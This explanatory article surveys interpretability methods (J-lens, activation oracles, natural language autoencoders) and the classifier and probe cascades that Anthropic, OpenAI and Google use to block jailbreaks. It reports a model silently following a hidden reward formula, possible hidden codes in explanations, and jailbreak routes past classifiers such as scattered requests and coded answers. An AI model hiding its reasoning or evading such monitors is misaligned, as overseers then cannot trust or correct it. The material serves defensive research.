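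In the naming experiment, the J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. On two-step questions, the remainder's figure fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space. A small share of the variance can therefore matter a great deal for this kind of reasoning.

Other processing barely uses the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 normally named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. After the team replaced "Spanish" with "French", it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width, but the lens showed numbers only when the researchers asked how long the lines were.

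The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position. The model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but with the most severe version of the removal it got almost none of the two-step questions right.

An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using some piece of information. The researchers point out that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might also bypass the J-space, which limits the method's use for detecting deception. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the averaging favours features that persist across many tokens and affect the output, and measurements on open models agree. A concept that matters only briefly may therefore be harder to see.

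*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens reads it approximately, with gaps and false positives. The reviewer would use the lens more to generate hypotheses than to confirm them, which seems right. In a comment on the review, one reader reported testing whether a released lens could detect hints that a model had followed without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only word frequencies, and the difference was too small to meet the margin the reader had set in advance.

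How well the lens works may also depend on the size of the model. *J-Lens* describes a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than this lens did in all 11 layers, even after the experimenters increased their fitting data from 30 sequences to 150. GPT-2 may do too little multi-step reasoning for the lens to find, but this experiment can't show whether that is why the replication failed.

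### The J++ lens

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. This could mean that early layers contain nothing that can be put into words, or that the lens works badly there.

*R-lens* provides evidence for the second explanation. It proposes that errors build up as software computes a Jacobian backwards from the final layer to the early ones, and it reduces them by treating some nonlinear parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the new lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. Removing the new directions also damaged the model's answers more than removing the old ones in nearly all the models tested, so the clearer words reflected directions that the models used to produce their answers.

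The averaging is also a problem because the J-lens gives every source position equal weight, even though some positions have very noisy derivatives. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) identifies a similar problem and proposes keeping only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) combined several repairs in October's J++ lens, described in *Circuits Updates*. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster, and learn how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly removes the clusters that produce poor readouts. They also use the R-lens's modified backward pass and filter out meaningless tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, like remarks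 at a lab meeting.

The J++ lens is still a single table at each layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens. But it still produces one token at a time. The word "reward" might come from a model planning to cheat or from one reading about dog training, and a list of words may not be enough to tell which.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and writes an answer. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they save an activation from a conversation after the user has asked for paradoxes about quantum mechanics, then train the oracle to answer a question about what the assistant is discussing.

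An oracle can be trained only on questions with known answers. Nobody has a reliable set of activations labelled with a model's secret intentions, so an oracle that answers questions about those intentions has to generalise from training questions about much more ordinary things.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and also found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles confidently made things up as well. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. A question can also hint at its answer, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can give a plausible answer without getting much from the activation. The researchers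 used a simple training recipe with one narrow dataset, so better oracles are probably possible.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted a method that needed neither known answers nor a question. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, resembles a sparse autoencoder whose middle part is ordinary text instead of a list of features. It consists of two language models:

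- The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The researchers call this an explanation.
- The reconstructor is a copy of the same model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation.

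As with a sparse autoencoder, the training objective is to minimise the average reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's version. This doesn't require anyone to know what h means. If the reconstructor can closely approximate h from the text alone, the text must carry information about h.

Training the two models directly didn't work well, because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token and wrote nonsense. The team therefore began with a supervised warm start. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

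The descriptions are guesses by another model, so they give the verbalizer some of Opus's habits as well as a language to write in. The next stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it the right answer. In the version for open models, each step works like this:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each into an estimate ĥ, and the reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so a closer estimate earns more.
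3. The algorithm makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those that beat the rest of the group. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its warm-start behaviour.
4. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary supervised training, with the real activations as its targets.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

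FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always returned the average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

For an invented example, take two activations of two numbers each, all scaled to length one, as in the real method:

| | Real activation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
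|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Second text | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Average | (0.6, 0) | | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64, or about 0.63. The first explanation was much better than the second, which the overall figure conceals.

For the real NLAs, the FVE typically rose from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training. The explanations also became more useful for predicting known facts about the text or the model's behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The unexplained 20–40% of the variance could still matter, since in the J-lens experiments a much smaller share could account for most of a concept's effect on the answer.

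NLAs take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics chips. Once trained, the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The J-lens, once built, needs only a matrix multiplication. NLAs are therefore better suited to studying a suspicious passage closely than to monitoring all of a model's traffic.

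### Do the explanations use a hidden code?

The training objective doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle learn a code in which the number of commas or the order of the paragraphs carries information that no human reader would notice. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose.

To look for a subtler code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes should have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Short summaries and rewrites that removed contradictions lowered it much more, but they also removed real content. Most of the information therefore seems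 to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Editing a plan

The team next tested whether the model was using what an explanation described. They repeated, with Opus 4.6, the couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the rhyme "rabbit". The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a steering vector. When they added this vector at the line break, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

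The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the successful lines were odd. The edited text contained "mouse", so the vector might have produced the successes just by making that word more likely, without changing a plan.

A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a single token in the system prompt and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

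This is better evidence, because the edit changed what the model was told about the reward and left the model to choose the number. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Even a reliable edit would leave some doubt about the rest of the explanation. The steering vector comes from the reconstructor's outputs for two texts, so it might work even if the verbalizer had made up everything except the words the researchers changed.

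### False details and recurring themes

Many statements in the explanations are false. For example, an NLA's explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included the claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the explanations against the original text and found a substantial rate of false claims. The rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE improved.

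In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a worse pattern in open models. They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released and judged that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. When they trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. The two teams studied different models and used different judges, which may explain why only one saw an increase. Lek and colleagues also checked claims against the source text, so they could have counted a correct statement about what the model was about to write as unsupported.

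The same explanations were still useful enough that a separate model, reading only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. An explanation can identify what a text is about but get details wrong. One text gave a stage name and then the person's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its explanation correctly picked up that the text was about somebody's real name, but invented several names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

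An explanation like this may help the reconstructor because even a wrong name indicates that the text is about people's names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence for this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but among false claims, deleting one related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

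Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. This is a strong argument against using the FVE as a measure of truth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges an explanation's claims one by one, because a mostly accurate explanation can still contain an important false claim.

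In practice, the best signs that a claim in an explanation is true are that it is general and that it recurs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the source text and found that those about its theme were true more often than those about names or quotations. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once.

A plausible reason is that the verbalizer sees one activation at a time and writes a new explanation for each. If a passage is about Korean history, many of its activations will contain some sign of that, so the theme has many chances to appear. A made-up book title will reappear only if the verbalizer makes it up again at another token. Repeated claims can still be false, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake twice.

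A larger problem is that researchers can check these rules only for claims about the text, such as whether a passage mentions a book. They can't look up whether a model was planning to deceive someone, and claims about a model's intentions may be more or less reliable than claims about books. The verbalizer's output might also include inferences that go beyond the activation, or leave out information the activation contains. For these reasons, Anthropic's researchers use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses and compare conditions when they run audits or measure evaluation awareness, and they check important findings by other means.

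Better training might reduce the number of false claims. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which changes what the verbalizer is rewarded for. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly narrows this to left or right. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the usual objective does not reward the improvement. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise, so ruling out up and down now earns a reward. On Gemma-3-12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 61%, still a majority but down from 78% with the standard method, and the explanations remained about as useful.

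*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first tries to recover the source text from an activation, then gives the recovered text to a separate model that answers questions about it. Compared with the strongest existing method, it recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often and details up to 9.3 points more often. A person can read the recovered text to see where an answer came from. But the text a model has read is usually available already, so the method would be most valuable for safety if it could also recover what the model had concluded from that text.

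## How do classifiers block jailbreaks?

A determined attacker can often get past a model's refusals, so several companies run a separate classifier alongside the model. Anthropic has described in detail how it builds such classifiers. Its first design, from January 2025, stopped most jailbreaks but was expensive to run, and attackers later found ways around it.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

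A common way to improve a model's refusals is to collect successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. Sharma and colleagues tried this before they turned to classifiers, and found the training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to code. Models trained this way also remained vulnerable to entire families of attack, such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions.

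Refusal training has improved since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out two months earlier. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds one prompt that works can use it again.

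A new model can also refuse harmful requests less reliably than earlier ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested an early variant of OpenAI's newest model with the biological classifiers switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading biological screening, which earlier models had usually refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers seem to have blocked requests that the early variant's own training had failed to make it refuse.

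A classifier adds little, however, if it misses the same attacks that the model fails to refuse. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

A separate classifier is also easier to update. Developers can retrain it when a new attack appears, without changing the model that writes the answers.

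### From written rules to training data

Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers because it is based on a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to block and which to allow. The first version used an input classifier, which read the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which read the model's answer. Both were language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned (trained further) for this one task.

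The published example of a constitution is about chemical weapons. Its harmful categories cover acquiring, producing, formulating and dispersing the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as getting around export controls. The list of harmless categories is much longer and includes school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking, and very basic information about chemical weapons. Some entries seem designed to stop the classifier from reacting to isolated words. For example, the harmful list includes "release systems" for a weapon, while the harmless list includes release systems for a computer program.

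The harmless list also includes phishing scams and ransomware. These are harmful, but this classifier is supposed to detect only chemical weapons, so a different safeguard would have to catch a jailbreak that produces a phishing email.

To turn the rules into examples, Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model wrote questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would otherwise have been mislabelled as harmful answers. The team also added ordinary harmless conversations from outside contractors.

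The main advantage of synthetic data is speed. When a new threat appears, developers can add a rule and generate examples without waiting to collect them from real attackers. But the classifier then learns from a language model's version of dangerous conversations, and real attackers may write differently.

Augmentation reduces this problem by making the examples more varied. Software translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. These changes were meant to preserve the meaning, so each new version could keep the original label. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new attacks, some spread over several messages.

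Classifier performance generally improved as Sharma and colleagues used more data, more kinds of augmentation and larger classifiers. But they warn that low-quality attacks in the data can make a classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each attack actually gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

### Training, thresholds and stopping midway

The input classifier is a language model that Anthropic trained to predict the correct label as the next token. It receives the user's prompt inside a template that describes the task. Anthropic also trained it to block prompts that try to set up a code between the user and the model it protects, because the output classifier might not recognise a coded answer.

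The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, since users expect an answer to appear as the model produces it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises:

loss = λ · L_text + L(y, p₁) + L(y, p₂) + … + L(y, p_T)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens, and L is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y. L_text is the ordinary error at predicting the next token. Adding it, weighted by λ, helps keep the classifier from overfitting.

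In use, the highest score so far matters more than the latest one, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores for four successive tokens would be 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The system stops the answer at the second token, and the lower scores that would have followed make no difference. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, however, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. The researchers therefore changed the estimate gradually:

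p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t)

In this formula, s_t is the classifier's score at token t. The weight ω starts at 0, so each token counts separately at first, and reaches 1 when training is three quarters complete.

The researchers then chose a threshold for each of the two classifiers. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could wrongly flag no more than 5% of single questions. For longer conversations, it could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. A third limit applied to a benchmark of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals.

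A classifier that stops an answer midway might stop it too late. To measure this, the team took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. If the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model then judged whether the part a user would have seen was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. The system did not block another 3.3% of the attempts.

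The software around the classifier has to work too. In an early test, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and for a while this looked like a universal jailbreak.

### What the first version cost

Sharma and colleagues tested the finished system on questions about chemical weapons, using jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had removed prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model, so the 86% shows how little the model's own refusal training helped against otherwise effective attacks, not how often a typical attack succeeds.

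The system required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

Most of the extra computation comes from the classifier reading text. In the sample used for the cost estimate, the average prompt was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so even a classifier much smaller than the main model needs a lot of computation to read them. That estimate is now out of date. Anthropic's newer production system screens traffic with a probe on the model's activations, and the company puts its overhead at roughly 1%.

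### Reading the prompt and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that the original design missed. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text, so the input classifier had little to detect. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could miss these answers.

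Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes, each time in the context of the conversation so far. A scattered request becomes visible if the model reassembles it in order to answer. If the answer uses an innocent word as code for a dangerous chemical, the prompt may reveal what the word means.

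Rereading the entire prompt for every batch would take a lot of compute, so the software stores the results of processing the earlier text and processes only what is new. The exchange classifier didn't need special training, because the team found that its standard input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges.

The exchange classifier still cost about 50% more to run than the two-classifier system, because it used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 for both prompts and answers. The older system used Haiku 3.5 for prompts and a smaller model for answers. But people hired to attack the exchange classifier found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. It also refused less real traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073% for Anthropic's later build of the two-classifier system. The two systems guarded different Claude models, though, so some of the difference in refusal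 rates may come from the traffic.

An exchange classifier checks one conversation at a time, so it can still miss a request that a user has split across several. To catch these requests, a company has to look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI does this with separate automated systems and reviews of suspicious accounts.

### The cost of a two-stage cascade

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best available classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. A small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger model, the only one that could refuse. The larger model was based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and took roughly three times as much compute to run.

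If c₁ is the cost of checking a conversation with the small model, c₂ is the cost with the large one, and e is the escalation rate (the share of conversations passed on), the average cost per conversation is:

C = c₁ + e · c₂

Setting c₂ to 1 makes c₁ about 0.33. With e = 0.1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43, or 43% of the compute needed to use the large model for everything. The small model accounts for about 77% of that total, which matches the share in the paper.

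| Escalation rate | Cost compared with using only the large model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 34% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 67% | 100% |

The cascade saves money as long as the escalation rate e is less than 1 − c₁/c₂, which here is two thirds. Halving the escalation rate from 10% to 5% would cut the total cost by only about 12%, while halving the cost of the small model would cut it by about 38%. That is a strong reason to look for a first stage that costs almost nothing, such as a probe.

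Overall, the new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. By the formula, the cascade accounts for a factor of about 2.3, and the rest came from newer models and more efficient software. The paper reports a threefold saving from the new large classifier alone. Multiplied by 2.3, that gives a saving of nearly seven times, which is more than the reported 5.4. Rounding or compute that the formula leaves out could explain the gap.

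### Why the first stage can raise so many false alarms

A 10% escalation rate would be intolerable as a refusal rate. Let p be the share of conversations that are harmful, r₁ the first stage's recall and f₁ its false-positive rate. Then:

e = p · r₁ + (1 − p) · f₁

Because harmful conversations are rare, e is nearly equal to f₁, and almost everything the small model escalates is harmless. This costs the company some computation, but the user gets a refusal only if the large model also flags the conversation:

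overall false-positive rate = f₁ · f₂

overall recall = r₁ · r₂

f₂ and r₂ measure the large model's performance on the conversations the small model escalates, which may be harder than average. The system refuses a harmless conversation only if both models wrongly flag it, so it can't refuse more harmless conversations than the large model would if it checked every conversation. In practice, the system refused 0.036% of real traffic, or about one in every 280 escalated conversations.

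The large model never receives harmful conversations that the small model misses, so the system's recall cannot exceed the small model's recall, r₁. If the large model catches 90% of the harmful conversations it receives, the system catches 89% of all harmful conversations when r₁ is 99%, but only 72% when r₁ is 80%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, and accepted the false alarms.

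An attacker who can fool the small model doesn't have to fool the large one. But attackers found serious weaknesses in the cascade at about the same rate as in the single exchange classifier, so the weaker first stage did not make the system noticeably easier to defeat in those tests.

### What OpenAI and Google filter

OpenAI and Google have also published descriptions of layered filters. The systems cover different harms and make the first cut in different ways:

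| Company | First check | Second check | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Does the exchange look harmful? | A larger exchange classifier | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | Is it about a sensitive topic? | A language model that reasons about the type of threat | Biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks |
| Google | Does a probe detect cyber misuse? | Gemini 2.5 Flash, in published tests | Cyberattacks |

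OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that detects whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a "safety reasoner" matches the model's response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations, which can pause an answer while another check determines whether to block it.

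Recognising a topic should be easier than recognising a jailbreak, and an attacker would have to disguise the topic as well as the intention. But a topic classifier's escalation rate depends on how often people normally discuss the topics it flags. If 20% of conversations were about biology or computer security, even a perfect topic classifier would escalate 20% of conversations, and nearly all of those would be harmless.

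OpenAI's safeguards have come to cover more risks as its models have become more capable. OpenAI said it activated biological and chemical safeguards for GPT-5 as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model, released in March 2026, as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a high level of cyber capability.

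For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the two-tier system had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, on examples chosen to be difficult. The results table does not include false-positive rates, so these figures aren't enough to compare the system with Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter cyber safeguards could inconvenience legitimate users, and it let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Cybersecurity is especially hard to filter because someone fixing a security hole may ask the same questions as someone who wants to exploit it. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and biologists access to a less restrictive configuration.

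Google has put probes that detect misuse for cyberattacks into production, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In tests, a cascade in which a probe passed some cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, made better predictions than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing to run, that would mean it passed only about 2% of cases to Flash.

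Google's wider safety policy covers more than cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the areas in which Google looks for dangerous capabilities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. A listed risk does not necessarily have a classifier that blocks it.

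## Can a model's own activations be used to detect misuse?

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, after the model it protects has already done so. A probe avoids most of that work by reusing the model's activations. It needs so little extra compute that it can run on every token of every conversation, as the first stage of a cascade.

### Why a probe costs so little

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per number. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost of a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, assuming 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each:

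2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token. Even Gemma 3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights, therefore performs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

Counting operations leaves out some of a probe's effects on speed and hardware use. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured these effects for a probe on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. The software held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same four graphics chips as the model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth chip reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but output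 per chip was then about 20% lower than with no probe.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its linear probes, which need little compute, performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. That was good enough for the first stage of a cascade, and later designs have performed better.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. The developer has to train a new probe for each new model, and outsiders without access to the activations can't use one.

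### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

At every token, the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, h_t. It then computes a logit, z_t = w·h_t + b, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, this probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that used fewer layers let through more.

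A single odd token can produce a high logit by accident, and in a live system one flag is enough to stop the answer. During training, the probe therefore averages the logits of the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

In use, the software replaces this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it only has to store one number between tokens.

The harder problem is that each training conversation has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose a conversation containing "Mix the nerve agent" is labelled harmful and one containing "Mix the cake batter" is labelled harmless. The first two words are the same, so the probe must give them the same score in both conversations. An ordinary loss treats every word as an equally important prediction of the label, so it penalises a low score on "Mix the" in the harmful conversation and a high score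 in the harmless one. The best compromise is 50%, so the probe would learn to give that score to a harmless opening.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

loss = u₁ · L(y, p₁) + u₂ · L(y, p₂) + … + u_T · L(y, p_T)

u_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / (exp(z̄₁ / τ) + … + exp(z̄_T / τ))

Here y is the label, p_t is the sigmoid of z̄_t, and L is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The weights u_t come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. A small τ concentrates the weight on the highest score, and a very large τ makes the weights nearly equal. The team used τ = 1.

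For the example, leave out the averaging over 16 tokens and suppose that a sensible probe produces these scores for the harmful conversation:

| Word | Logit | Probability of harm | Penalty L | Ordinary weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 25% | 0.2% |
| the | −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 25% | 0.2% |
| nerve | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 25% | 11.9% |
| agent | 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 25% | 87.7% |

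Suppose also that it gives every word of the cake conversation a logit of −3. The total loss for both conversations is then:

| | "Mix the" scored at 5% | "Mix the" scored at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| Softmax-weighted loss | 0.14 | 0.79 |

Training lowers the loss, so the ordinary version raises the opening's score to 50%, while the weighted version leaves it near 5%. The probe also can't do well by scoring everything as harmless. If all four words of the harmful conversation had a logit of −3, their weights would be equal and the loss for that conversation would rise from 0.09 to 3.05.

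The weighting also penalizes false alarms heavily, because a confident wrong score in a harmless conversation receives most of the weight. This suits a system in which one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer. In the team's tests, combining averaging and weighting worked best, and using either one alone let fewer attacks through than using neither.

### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

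When every detector was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe stopped more attacks than the small language model used as the first stage of Anthropic's earlier cascade. It stopped almost as many as the larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone. Combining the two language-model classifiers helped only a little, although it used more compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two language-model classifiers did. This probably explains the gain, because a second detector is most useful when it catches what the first one misses.

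One plausible reason the errors differ is that both language models read only the text of the conversation, while the probe reads the protected model's activations. To answer a disguised request, the protected model usually has to work out what it means. Its activations could therefore contain signs of that meaning even when the separate classifier misses it.

The production system combines the two logits:

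z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined logit is 0.65, or about a 66% probability that the exchange is harmful. If the classifier's logit is −4, indicating much more confidence that the exchange is harmless, the combined logit is −0.7, or about 33%. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but the probe's score still counts after the probe escalates an exchange. In the earlier cascade, only the larger model's output counted after escalation.

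The team chose the weights using the same attacks it used to report the results, which could make the combination look slightly better than it is. The effect should be small, since there was only one weight to choose and an equal split worked almost as well as the best one.

### One million exchanges

Anthropic tried the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which means scoring real exchanges without acting on the result. At the rates it measured, one million exchanges would pass through the system as follows:

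1. The probe scores all 1,000,000 while the model is writing.
2. It escalates about 55,000 of them (5.5%) to the Haiku classifier.
3. The combined score leads to about 500 refusals (0.05%), and the other 54,500 escalated exchanges continue.

Only about one escalation in 110 ends in a refusal. Nobody knows how many of the 500 were real attempts to get help with a weapon rather than false alarms.

The second step explains why the system needs so little compute. The probe adds almost none, so the system uses on average about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on every exchange. The earlier cascade, which had a language model as its first stage, needed about 43%. That is about eight times as much, which matches the reported saving.

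The paper compares the cost and refusal rates of four systems:

| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

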